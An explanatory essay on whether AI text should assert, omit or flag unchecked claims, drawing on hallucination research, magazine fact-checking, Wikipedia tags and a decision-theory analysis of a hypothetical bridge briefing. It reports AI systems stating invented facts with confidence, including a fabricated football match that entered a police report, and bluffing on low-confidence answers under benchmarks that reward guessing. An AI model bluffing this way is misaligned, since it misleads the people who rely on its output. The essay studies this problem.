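# Flagging Unverified Claims in AI Output, Compared with Asserting or Abstaining

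## What can a model do with a claim it has not checked?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. People use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, to draft reports, summaries and briefings full of names, dates and figures. Some of those details are false but usually read just like the true ones. When a model comes to an unconfirmed detail, it can state it plainly, leave it out, or include it and mark it for the reader to check. The choice matters most to whoever has to approve the text, because that person rarely has time to check everything.

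### A briefing with 100 claims

Suppose a city council official asks a model for a briefing on the city's bridges. The briefing contains 100 claims, of which 80 are true and 20 are false. A claim here is any statement that can be checked separately, such as a date or a cost. A manager must approve the briefing this afternoon and has time to check 30 claims against the council's records. The numbers are hypothetical, but the situation is fairly ordinary. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI output embarrassed governments.

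One sentence concerns a footbridge, and the model has little to go on for the date of the last inspection. The sentence can come out in three ways:

- Assertion: "The Mill Lane footbridge opened in 1974 and last had a full inspection in March 2019."
- Omission: "The Mill Lane footbridge opened in 1974."
- Flag: "The Mill Lane footbridge opened in 1974 and last had a full inspection in March 2019 (please check this date)."

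The first version gives the manager the date but no reason to check it. The second leaves the date out, which removes a possible error but also loses a date that may be correct and useful, and the manager can't tell that anything is missing. The third keeps the date but requires one check.

If the model asserts all 100 claims, the manager has no reason to check one before another. A manager who checks 30 at random will find six of the 20 errors on average, and the other 14 will go out with the manager's approval.

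### Why the false claims read like the true ones

Researchers call a plausible false statement from a language model a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The paper also counts an answer as a hallucination if it contradicts the user's prompt, for example by miscounting the letters in a word the user typed. The 20 errors in the briefing all contradict facts about the outside world, not the prompt.

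Part of the explanation is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict words across a huge body of text. That text has no labels for true and false, and the model picks up whatever follows a pattern. Large models seldom misspell because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares the task to learning a pet's birthday from its photograph, which no program could do, however advanced. The model does learn where a date goes in a sentence and what one looks like, so it can produce a well-formed date that is not based on any evidence.

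Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turned this into a theorem. They start from an easier job than writing, which is to judge whether a given text is valid. Any language model can do that job: take the probability it gives to the text, and count the text as valid if the probability exceeds one divided by the number of possible wrong texts. Now test these judgments on a mixture, half of it true text and half random errors. The model's rate of false output is then at least

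2 × (share of the mixture misjudged) − (number of valid texts ÷ number of wrong texts) − (calibration gap).

The calibration gap is the difference between how often the model's own output passes the threshold and how often real text does, and ordinary pretraining pushes it towards zero. If a birthday appears nowhere in the training text, and "I don't know" is excluded as an answer, the model can do no better than assign equal probability to all 365 dates. The true date then gets a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model misjudges every true statement in the mixture. True statements make up half the mixture, so the bound is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is also how often a uniform guess among 365 dates is wrong.

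This holds even if the training text contains no errors. In a simplified setting, the same paper derives a rule of thumb that, for arbitrary facts, the pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, say in a single obituary, one should expect false answers on at least 20% of birthdays. Country capitals appear very often, and models rarely get them wrong.

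Developers use later stages of training to remove such errors, with some success, but the way they score models works against this. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. OpenAI gives figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model ranks higher on accuracy even though it made nearly three times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues add that this kind of scoring gives no credit for expressing doubt or omitting a dubious detail, so neither alternative to the plain footbridge sentence would be rewarded. Human preferences have a similar effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of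 LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a circuit, on by default, that leads it to reply that it has too little information. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates a competing signal that shuts the circuit off. When researchers artificially activated that signal for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the model replied quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without this intervention if the model recognises a name but has no other facts about the person.

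Whether hallucination is inevitable depends partly on what counts as hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can match the truth on every input. OpenAI argues that hallucination is not inevitable because a model can always abstain. Both can be right, since an abstention is neither false nor the correct answer. But a model that avoids error by writing nothing will not satisfy the manager, who needs a briefing.

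Newer models still have this problem. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The firm also computes an index from −100 to 100 that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and treats refusals as neutral. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score on the index, 54.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the word hallucination more narrowly, for an error that the model delivers without appropriate qualification. Under this definition, a wrong inspection date with a suitable flag is an error but not a hallucination. The definition covers two different cases. In the first, a bluff, the model gives the date a low probability but states it flatly anyway. In the second, the model gives the date a high probability, states it flatly, and is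 wrong. The term "confident error" is best kept for the second case, because expressing doubt better can fix a bluff but not an error the model has no doubt about.

### Doubtful and unchecked

"Please check this date" doesn't explain why the date needs checking. The date may be uncertain, meaning the model gives it a low or middling probability of being right, or it may be unverified, meaning nobody has compared it with a source. The first reason concerns the model's confidence and the second concerns whether anyone has checked, so either can apply without the other. A model may be 99% confident that the opening year was 1974, but the year stays unverified until someone checks the records. If a clerk finds in the inspection log a date that the model had rated at 30%, that date is verified despite the model's low confidence.

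A false statement in an English police report illustrates why a claim's history matters. In October 2025 West Midlands Police wrote a report for the Birmingham safety advisory group, which was considering whether fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match at Aston Villa. The report said Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary, cites an interviewee who traced the statement to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI tool. Gizmodo reported that West Ham had played the Greek team Olympiacos that day. Microsoft said it could not reproduce the error.

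The probability that the model behind Copilot gave to the match is unknown, but the history of the claim was easier to establish. Cooke found that some of the material in the report had never passed through the force's intelligence structure, and that the force had not properly validated everything it relied on. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) said the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence". The advisory group had first decided to exclude the fans eight days before it received the report, so the nonexistent match alone does not explain the ban. But the group's chair intended to use the report to reconsider the question from scratch.

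A note reading "not validated" would have suited other parts of the same report as well as the AI's contribution. The report said that 5,000 officers were deployed in Amsterdam for an earlier Maccabi match. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200, and that they had mentioned the figure of 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. A flag based on whether a claim has been checked covers errors of any origin. It requires no insight into a model's confidence, only a record of who has checked what, which newsrooms have long kept.

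If the model wrote the bridge briefing from memory, nobody has checked any of the 100 claims, so a flag that means "unchecked" belongs on all of them. The flags would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone choose which 30 to check. A flag based on doubt can single out a few claims, but its usefulness depends on how well the model can tell which claims are likely to be wrong, and it will miss errors the model is confident about.

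### Refusals, omissions, disclaimers and hedges

Abstaining can mean declining the whole request or omitting a single claim. The two are the same for a short question that asks only for one claim, such as the inspection date. For the briefing, declining the whole request avoids 20 false claims but also loses 80 true ones, while omitting the inspection date loses at most one true claim. The model can also state the omission ("the date of the last inspection is missing here") so that the manager knows there is something to look up.

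Dropping a single claim is harder when the rest of the text depends on it. A briefing, for example, may state an inspection date and use it to work out when the next inspection is due. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, considered replacing doubtful statements with a standard "I don't know" marker, but found that the result is often incoherent, as in a mathematical solution where later steps build on earlier ones. They chose to print the complete response and highlight the uncertain claims.

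A flag attaches to a particular claim. A general disclaimer, such as a line under the text warning that AI can make mistakes, applies equally to the opening year and the inspection date, so it doesn't help the manager decide which to check first. Hedging every sentence with "reportedly" or "it appears that" has a similar problem. The wording may fairly reflect the model's overall error rate, but as Yona and colleagues point out, a uniform hedge gives no information about any single answer. They have in mind something more local, such as a mark on one date or one line of code.

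The model could also write that the last inspection took place "some years ago". Kalai and colleagues give a similar pair of answers to a question about a date: "September 30" and "Sometime in autumn". The vaguer answer is more likely to be true and is often better. But it is still an assertion of a weaker claim, and it contains no request to check anything.

### Calibration and discrimination

How well a model can flag claims based on doubt depends on its confidence scores, the probabilities it attaches to its claims. Two properties of these scores matter, and people often confuse them.

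A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its claims that turn out true. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. If the model rates 50 of the briefing's claims at 90%, 45 should be true.

Discrimination is the ability of the scores to rank true claims above false ones. A model can be well calibrated without discriminating at all. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. A model that put 80% on each of the briefing's 100 claims would also be perfectly calibrated, since 80 are true, but the manager would again have to pick 30 at random. If it instead put 95% on every true claim and 90% on every false one, the scores would be badly calibrated, because none of the claims rated at 90% is true. Yet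 a manager who checked the lowest scores first would find all 20 errors in the first 20 checks.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true claims score 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The true claim scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Yona and colleagues found values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 in published work on realistic factual questions. The briefing has 80 × 20 = 1,600 true-false pairs, and at 0.75 the model would rank 400 of them in the wrong order.

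The manager can make only 30 checks, so he or she depends first on discrimination. Calibration matters more for deciding how doubtful a claim must be before it is flagged, which also depends on how much harm an error would do.

### What the manager needs

Human oversight here means the manager's ability to find and correct the model's errors in the time available before acting on the briefing. How well a response supports that oversight depends on how many of the 20 errors the manager finds or never receives, how many of the 80 true claims are kept, and how many of the 30 checks the manager uses.

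A model can easily do well on one of these measures by giving up another. Refusing lets no errors through and uses no checks, but it keeps none of the claims. Flagging all 100 claims keeps them all, but the manager again catches about six errors. This is over-flagging, where there are too many flags to guide anyone. If the model flagged only the 20 false claims, the manager would find every error, keep every true claim and have ten checks left over, but no real model places flags that well. Yona and colleagues nevertheless see expressed doubt as a third option besides answering and abstaining, and they connect it with oversight because it prompts people to verify claims. However, a flagged error stays in the briefing if nobody checks it.

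## How do professional fact-checkers handle an unconfirmed claim?

Magazines have long used fact-checkers, who neither write nor edit the article, to go through each draft claim by claim. Before publication, the checker confirms each claim, corrects it, or agrees with the editor on what to do about it. Sites such as PolitiFact also call their work fact-checking, but they examine statements that politicians and others have already made in public.

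### Checking a feature line by line

In March 2015 The Atlantic published "What ISIS Really Wants", Graeme Wood's feature on the religious beliefs behind the Islamic State. In *Word by Word, Line by Line*, an email to the magazine's subscribers, Rolzhausen (2023) explained how she checked one short section of the feature. She first read the piece a few times and learned about the subject. At The Atlantic, the writer then either adds source notes to the draft or talks the checker through it, and Rolzhausen asks what the author is most worried about, which she considers the most important question.

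A draft with such notes is called an annotated copy. The Open Notebook's *Surviving the Grind of Fact-Checking* describes one that David Lande, a fact-checker at National Geographic, called "a shining example". It was Joel Bourne's 2010 article "California's Pipe Dream", which had 86 footnotes for about 2,700 words. The notes gave a phone number and email address for each person Bourne had interviewed, links to online documents, and the titles of the books he had used. Lande was also struggling with another feature of about the same length that had only ten footnotes. He had to track down its sources himself, though its claims were not necessarily less accurate. Zach Zorich, a former checker at Discover magazine, warns that a checker in that position may consult different experts from the writer's, which can change the article a great deal.

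According to *Is That a Fact?*, a chapter from a handbook for fact-checkers, authors invariably lack an adequate source for some of their facts, and the checker often has to find one.

The checker next marks what needs checking. Rolzhausen underlines every fact in red pencil and draws circled stars beside legally sensitive passages, which she checks three times. *Is That a Fact?* works through a passage by John McPhee about the aquifer under the Pine Barrens, a forested area of New Jersey. McPhee wrote that the aquifer would hold thirty times as much water as New York City's reservoir system at full capacity. The checker has to confirm both the ratio and that each place McPhee names is part of that system. The only statement in the passage that looks speculative, that the aquifer "can be said to be untapped", is underlined in red just as the water's temperature, 54 degrees, is. The underline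 means that nobody has checked the sentence yet, whether or not the checker thinks it is true.

In Borel's *Fact-checking 101*, a tip sheet for health journalists, the checker contacts human sources early because they take time to reply, and checks the easier facts while waiting.

Cross, in *We need fact-checkers more than ever. Here's how to work with one*, recalls phoning sources as an intern at SHAPE magazine. She read each fact aloud separately, including the person's hair colour and the spelling of their name, and crossed it out on the manuscript once the source confirmed it. Quotations are harder to check because people often want to take back what they said, as a New Yorker checker told the Columbia Journalism Review. Borel advises checkers to listen to the recording and to avoid telling sources that they are hearing their exact words. Rolzhausen doesn't treat a source's objection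 as a reason to drop a quote if the wording, attribution and context are right.

These calls turn up errors that no reader could have spotted. *Fact-checking and managing mistakes* (Isom, 2025) reproduces part of a checker's conversation with a book collector. The draft said she began collecting in earnest in the 1980s, but she said it was the 1960s. The draft also said that local professors had borrowed her books for their classes, which they had not, and a passage about a rare book confused two books. The errors were as specific and plausible as the correct statements around them, much like the false claims in the bridge briefing.

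Checkers tick off or cross out each fact as they confirm it. Borel describes an on-screen version in which the checker highlights or bolds the whole text at the start, then removes the formatting fact by fact. Marking every claim would be over-flagging for the manager, who can check only 30, but the magazine checker intends to check them all, so the marks only have to show which claims are left.

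A tick applies only to the wording the checker saw. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Time magazine checker who asked the management consultant Peter Drucker what kind of dog he had. Drucker, whose beagle was senile, lame and half blind, said "hunting dog", and she wrote that down. The writer then changed it to a "ferocious German Shepherd". Borel tells checkers to make sure the corrections remain in every later version of a story.

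### When a claim can't be confirmed

Rolzhausen describes a section of Wood's article that, in draft, attributed a view about the caliphate to friends of Musa Cerantonio, an Australian known for guiding foreigners who wanted to join the Islamic State. Cerantonio told Rolzhausen that the person was someone he communicated with in chat rooms, not a friend. Wood realised at once whom Cerantonio meant, and he and Rolzhausen changed the line to describe a Western convert within the group.

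The draft also said that the group's leaders would "remove themselves from Islam" if they failed to appoint a caliph. Cerantonio had told Wood this, but he was more moderate when Rolzhausen asked him directly. A preacher who supported the group and a Princeton scholar of its ideology also thought the wording too strong. A footnote to the original interview would have been accurate but would not have revealed the problem. Rolzhausen takes such problems back to the author and suggests alternative wording.

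In a guide for the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), Mariam Elba, who led the fact-checking desk at The Intercept, lists three questions the desk used to decide whether it was sure enough of a statement. Can we say with confidence that the statement is true? Could we show evidence that would persuade a sceptic? Can we imagine a realistic case in which new evidence forces us to print a correction? If the answers were unsatisfactory, the checkers looked for another source or proposed different wording. The second question is the hardest for a language model to satisfy, because a high confidence score would not persuade a sceptic.

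Suppose a magazine were about to print the sentence on the Mill Lane footbridge, and the checker could not confirm the inspection date. There are four usual outcomes:

- Cut: "The Mill Lane footbridge opened in 1974."
- Soften: "The Mill Lane footbridge opened in 1974 and may last have had a full inspection in 2019."
- Attribute: "The Mill Lane footbridge opened in 1974 and, according to its former engineer, last had a full inspection in March 2019."
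- Print on the author's word: the original sentence, unchanged.

How fact-checkers handle an unconfirmed claim depends partly on whether anyone could check it. Commonweal, drawing on an account by McPhee, reports that The New Yorker usually cuts a claim that could be checked but that nobody has managed to verify. If a claim can't be checked, or the magazine lets it through unverified for some other reason, it goes "on author", meaning that the writer alone vouches for it. *Is That a Fact?* gives the example of a doctor who describes treating a patient and need not document every interaction. An inspection date should be in the council's records, so The New Yorker's practice would favour leaving out an unconfirmed one.

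Magazines that are careful about accuracy remove many unconfirmed claims instead of printing them with a warning, which is a point in favour of omission. But they do so only after someone has tried to confirm the claims, whereas a model that silently drops the inspection date removes it before anyone has tried to check it.

Fact-checkers also commonly soften a claim's wording, and Borel reports that a colleague called hedge words "the error bars of fact-checking". Attributing a claim requires a real source, and the engineer in the example is invented. A model that added him to a briefing without evidence would make a second error that hid the first.

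Editors can overrule the checker by writing "stet", Latin for "let it stand", to restore the original text. Borel advises checkers to record who did so and where, so that if the sentence turns out to be wrong, everyone knows who made the decision.

### TK and CQ

Journalists also mark missing information in a draft with "TK", which stands for "to come", according to a newsroom glossary from Poynter (2025), a journalism institute. A writer who didn't have the inspection date could put "last had a full inspection in TK". Few English words contain the letters "tk", so an editor can easily find every TK before the article goes to print.

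TK marks missing information, as would a note in the bridge briefing that the inspection date is missing, but the editor learns less from TK about what to look for. Wikipedia's *To come (publishing)* quotes the Chicago Manual of Style, a standard guide for American publishers, which calls the abbreviation "imprecise" and recommends describing exactly what is missing. A writer could follow that advice by putting "Date of last full inspection TK" in the briefing.

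"CQ" has the opposite function. A reporter or editor puts it after something that looks wrong but is right, such as an odd spelling, so that the copy desk will leave it alone. Poynter traces it to the Latin *cadit quaestio*, "the question falls". A glossary from the textbook publisher McGraw Hill explains it as an unprinted note that "this information has been checked". CQ saves the copy desk from rechecking a claim, but this is useful only if the reporter did check it. A wrong CQ is worse than no mark because it makes the copy editor less likely to catch the error.

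A language model could produce either mark. It only needs to detect that it lacks a fact to write TK, but it can't honestly write CQ unless it has compared the claim with a source.

### Newspapers and spot checks

Rolzhausen says checking every claim takes from a few hours for a very short article to months for a complex one with legal risks. Cross says writers usually have a week or two for it between the last round of editing and production, and freelance checkers often charge $50 an hour or more. Book publishers generally leave checking to the author, and Cross sold a mountain bike to pay for a checker for her first book.

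At daily newspapers, by contrast, Isom describes editors who check selected facts in a story and call the reporter, who stays available to answer questions. No one calls every source to go through the story again. Errors they miss come to light after publication, often because a reader complains, and the paper then prints a correction. At The Birmingham News in Alabama, whoever was responsible for a mistake had to fill in a form for the paper's most senior editor, explaining how it had happened and how they would avoid repeating it.

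Spot checks are now more typical. Elba writes that full-time checkers have become rare as budgets have shrunk, and that reporters are often solely responsible for checking their own stories. Like a newspaper editor, the manager with the bridge briefing doesn't have time to check every claim and has to decide which ones to check.

Borel's list of what to check on a small budget begins with anything that could lead to a lawsuit and with tricky technical explanations, and also includes facts that are easy to look up and easy to get wrong. Elba adds statistics, dates, superlatives, spellings of names and statements that disparage someone. In the briefing, the manager would check the repair costs, the inspection dates and any sentence blaming a contractor before a general description of the river. The manager can rank claims without a confidence score, using the harm an error would do and the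 kinds of claim that people often get wrong.

The lists come from experience with human reporters, and neither guide measures how many errors the lists catch. They may also suit AI text. Elba says checkers most often blame errors on journalists writing from memory, and names titles, dates, figures and quotations as typical cases. A model without access to documents also writes from memory, and is similarly prone to errors in arbitrary details such as dates.

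### Flags that readers see

Readers don't see the marks that magazine fact-checkers make on a draft, but news agencies regularly publish warnings such as "Reuters could not independently verify the report". These warnings are common in war coverage, where an army may announce that it has taken a village that no reporter can reach. The announcement is news even if it is false, so the agency reports it, names the army as the source and adds that it has been unable to check the claim.

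Like a flag on an AI claim, this notice lets the agency publish potentially important information without vouching for it. It marks the claim as unverified but gives no estimate of how likely it is to be true. Unlike an AI flag, it isn't really meant to make readers check the claim, since most have no way to find out who holds the village. It identifies the army that made the claim so that readers can consider that army's record of honesty. A model that produces a date from memory often has no comparable source to name.

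Wikipedia's "citation needed" tag is a closer parallel, because editors use it to request a check. Any editor can attach it to an unsourced statement. The guidance on Wikipedia's "citation needed" page describes the tag as a request to another editor, and "never, in itself, an 'improvement'" to the article. Under that guidance, editors should tag claims that are probably true, delete claims that are unlikely to be true, and immediately remove unsourced controversial material about living people. Wikipedia therefore uses both flags and omission, depending on how plausible a claim is and how much damage it could do.

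Many "citation needed" tags stay in place for a long time. The Signpost (2011), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, counted over 200,000 articles with unsourced statements. *Citation Needed* (Redi, Morgan and colleagues, 2019) put the number of articles with at least one tag at more than 350,000 in February 2019. By May 2024 it was 520,608, according to the "citation needed" page. These figures count articles, each of which may have several tags.

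Each tag also carries the month in which an editor added it. In September 2022, a list on Wikipedia showed 1,903 articles with unsourced statements dating from February 2007. In March 2026, Wikipedia's backlog page still showed 833 from that month. Editors had dealt with 1,070 in between, or about 25 a month, and the remaining tags had gone unresolved for 19 years. February 2007 was the oldest month left on the list, so these tags don't show how long a typical tag lasts. A tag that an editor resolves within a day never appears in an old backlog.

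More tags can mean that more people are looking for unsourced claims, so the growth in tags does not show that Wikipedia has become less reliable. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023) describes a decade of improving references, and partly credits Citation Hunt, a tool that helps editors find tagged statements to work on. Redi and colleagues also point out that almost all articles contain some unverified claims, so a sentence without a tag has not necessarily been checked.

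The reason for a tag is often unclear. Editors can type a reason when they add a tag, and Redi and colleagues analysed more than 200,000 tags to learn why editors had wanted a source. They abandoned the attempt because editors used the field inconsistently, for example to note a broken link or the date. Someone who finds such a tag years later has to work out what the first editor was worried about.

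Wikipedia's volunteers have done better with another tag, which marks articles that have no references at all. *Unreferenced articles backlog drive* (SunloungerFrog, 2026) reports that this tag was on 314,663 articles in December 2010 and only about 39,000 in early 2026. A group of volunteers holds organised drives to reduce the backlog, with the aim of reaching zero, and more than 150 people joined the one in March 2026. The two tags are not quite comparable, because one good reference can be enough to take an article off this list, while an article with ten sentences tagged "citation needed" may need ten. Still, the backlog with organised drives shrank by almost 90%, while the number of articles with "citation needed" more than doubled.

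### What carries over to a chatbot

Magazines don't rely on writers to spot their own errors. *Is That a Fact?* describes a leading cancer specialist who wrote about two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2, as though they were one, because he assumed lay readers wouldn't care about the difference. He had no doubts to report, but his checker read the medical studies, saw that the distinction mattered and corrected the error throughout the article. Rolzhausen asks writers what worries them, but she uses the answer as extra information and still underlines everything.

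At a magazine, therefore, a claim needs checking if it is unverified, and doubt helps the checker decide where to take particular care. A chatbot that flags only the claims it doubts leaves other unverified claims unflagged, and it would not have flagged the specialist's mistake.

The marks also work because a particular person is responsible for each one. A checker has to resolve each red underline before the article goes to print, and an editor who overrules the checker answers for the result. A "citation needed" tag has a date but no deadline, and no particular editor has to respond to it. An office could fairly easily give flags in AI text an owner and a deadline. For the manager's purposes, the flags would work like TK if the council required a named clerk to confirm, change or remove every flagged claim, and record what they did, before a briefing left the building.

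Much chatbot use has no such stage. Someone who asks a chatbot about a bridge, a medicine or a tenancy law is usually both the checker and the audience. They may have no colleague to pass the flagged claim to, no records to consult and no way to contact anyone who knows. They also lack the annotated copy, unless the model looked the claim up and attached its source. Rolzhausen could ask Wood whom Cerantonio had meant, and Wood remembered. A model asked where it got a date may generate a plausible answer that also needs checking.

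A fact-checker is paid to clear 86 footnotes, but a person asking an AI a quick question may not want to clear even one. Whether readers of AI text follow up on flags at all is a question for experiments. If they don't, the flag stays in the text, as it does on Wikipedia, but a private conversation has no other editors who might find it later.

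## When is a flag better than asserting or leaving out?

Suppose a model gives its date for the footbridge's last inspection a 70% chance of being right. Whether it should print the date depends on how much harm a wrong date would do, and the choice to add a flag also depends on how the manager will respond to it. Long before chatbots existed, engineers worked out a simpler case in which a machine can only answer or decline.

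### Answering or declining

In 1957 C. K. Chow, who was working on machines that read printed characters, studied when such a machine should reject a mark instead of naming a character, as when a smudged 3 could be an 8. Chow showed that the best policy is to name the most likely character if its probability meets a fixed threshold, and otherwise to reject the mark. The threshold depends only on how much worse an error is than a rejection, and how much worse a rejection is than a correct reading.

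The same rule works for claims. Give a model one point for each true claim it states, take away c points for each false one, and give nothing for a claim it leaves out. If a claim has probability p of being true, stating it earns on average

p − c(1 − p).

If a true claim earns one point, a false claim loses c points, and leaving the claim out scores zero, then asserting is better than leaving out when the claim's probability of being true is above c/(1 + c). If a false claim loses four points, the threshold is 80%, so the model should leave out an inspection date that it rates as 70% likely to be correct. If a false claim loses only one point, the threshold is 50% and the model should state the date.

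If wrong answers carry no penalty, the confidence threshold for answering is zero and a model should always guess. Kalai and colleagues blame this kind of scoring for persistent hallucinations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists eight widely cited benchmarks that grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for expressing uncertainty. They include GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software bugs. Kalai and colleagues want to change how such benchmarks are scored because they dominate the leaderboards, and think that adding more hallucination tests would help less. A tester who wants answers only above a confidence threshold t can set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t), which is nine points for a threshold of 90%.

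Even a small penalty for wrong answers can change a ranking. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini gave two more right answers per 100 questions than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but also 49 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, o4-mini loses its lead once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 points.

Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener developed a general theory of systems that can decline to answer in 2010, and researchers now call the approach selective prediction. It describes a system by its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini had a coverage of 48% and a selective risk of 54%, so it was wrong on about a quarter of all the questions. Raising the confidence threshold for answering reduces coverage or leaves it unchanged, but it reduces risk only if wrong answers tend to have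 lower confidence scores than right ones.

### Adding a flag

When Chow's machine rejected a character, a person could look at it. Flagging a claim is closer to this than silently leaving it out, because a flag passes the doubtful case to a person, along with the chatbot's best guess, while nobody looks at a claim that was left out.

The calculation below adds a flag as a third action. It is an illustration with invented costs, not an established result. Suppose the reader checks every flagged claim, always reaches the right verdict, and spends time worth k points on each check. A true claim stays in the text and earns 1 − k. The reader deletes a false claim, which leaves a score of −k. On average the flag earns

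p(1 − k) + (1 − p)(−k) = p − k.

A flag is therefore better than omission when p is above k. It is better than assertion when k is less than c(1 − p), the average damage from stating the claim unchecked, or equivalently when p is below 1 − k/c. If a false claim loses four points (c = 4) and a check loses 0.1 (k = 0.1), flagging is best for every claim whose probability of being true is between 10% and 97.5%.

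The table gives average scores with these costs. The last column is for a reader who checks only half the flagged claims and accepts the rest unchecked.

| Chance the claim is true | Assert | Leave out | Flag, always checked | Flag, checked half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −3.75 | 0 | −0.05 | −1.90 |
| 50% | −1.50 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.55 |
| 70% | −0.50 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
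| 99% | 0.95 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

If the model can only assert a claim or leave it out, it should leave out everything below 80%. If it can also flag claims and the reader is diligent, it is worth flagging most of those claims, as well as claims at 90%, which the model would otherwise have asserted.

### Readers who skip the check

Real readers will not check everything. If they check a share q of the flags and treat the remaining claims as plain assertions, a flag earns on average

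q(p − k) + (1 − q)[p − c(1 − p)].

This beats omission only when p is above

(qk + (1 − q)c) / (1 + (1 − q)c).

With the same costs, the lower limit for flagging is 10% if readers check every flag, 35% if they check nine in ten, and 68.3% if they check half, so even a few skipped checks raise it considerably. If they check none, it is 80%, which is Chow's threshold, because an ignored flag has the same effect as an assertion. The inspection date, at 70%, is only just worth flagging for a reader who checks half the time.

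The upper limit stays at 97.5% as long as the reader checks some of the flags, because a flag does better than the assertion it replaced when the reader checks it and no worse when the reader skips it. The case for flagging is therefore much safer for claims the model would otherwise assert than for those it would otherwise omit.

The result also depends on what readers do with flagged claims they don't check. Suppose the manager checks half the flagged claims and crosses out the rest. The expected value of a flag is then q(p − k), which is better than omission for any claim with p above 10%, however small q is. The risk comes from readers who see a flag but use the claim without checking it.

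A band from 10% to 97.5% could cover most of the 100 claims in the bridge briefing, but the manager can check only 30. Each check takes a few minutes and also leaves one fewer for the other claims, which raises k. If k reaches 0.4, the band shrinks to between 40% and 90%, and at 0.8 it closes.

As checking takes more effort, flagging remains worthwhile longest for claims that are about 80% likely to be true, because they benefit most from a check. Leaving aside that effort, checking a claim at 80% gains 0.8 points over the better of asserting and omitting it. The gain is 0.2 points at 95%, and also at 20%, where the model could have omitted the claim at little loss. If the model has to print every claim, the manager should check the least likely ones first. If the model can also omit claims, it should drop the least likely ones and flag those that are probably true but not safe to assert.

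### What abstention costs in true answers

These calculations treat each claim separately and take its probability as known. Yona and colleagues simulated what happens across many answers when the confidence scores are imperfect. They generated 25,000 artificial answers, 25% of them wrong, and gave each a score. Right answers tended to score higher, but the two groups overlapped, in a pattern modelled on published results for language models. The researchers then calibrated the scores almost perfectly, so the only remaining problem was weak discrimination between right and wrong answers (AUROC 0.71).

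Withholding the lowest-scoring answers until errors fell from 25% to 5% of all questions also removed 52% of the correct answers. Out of 100 questions, the model would go from 75 right and 25 wrong to 36 right, 5 wrong and 59 unanswered. About 12% of the 41 remaining answers would still be wrong, and reducing that figure to 5% would mean withholding even more correct answers.

Better discrimination between correct and incorrect answers means losing fewer correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range that Yona and colleagues found for realistic factual questions, the same reduction in errors loses about 28% of correct answers. The loss falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. These figures come from artificial scores, and would differ somewhat if the scores for correct and incorrect answers overlapped differently at the same AUROC.

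Flagging the 59 answers instead of withholding them would give the reader 59 checks, of which 39 would confirm a right answer and 20 would find an error. A reader who did them all would keep all 75 right answers and miss only 5 errors. With the scoring used above, asserting all 100 answers scores −25, withholding the 59 scores 16, and flagging them scores 49. But if the reader checks only half the flags and accepts the rest, flagging scores 12, and withholding is better. Flagging keeps right answers that withholding would lose, but it takes the reader's time, and a reader with no time to check may be better off if the uncertain answers are left out.

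Yona and colleagues see the same trade-off in real models tested on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. Most leading models answered nearly everything and made many errors. More reliable models declined far more questions and gave fewer right answers overall. No model combined high accuracy with few errors.

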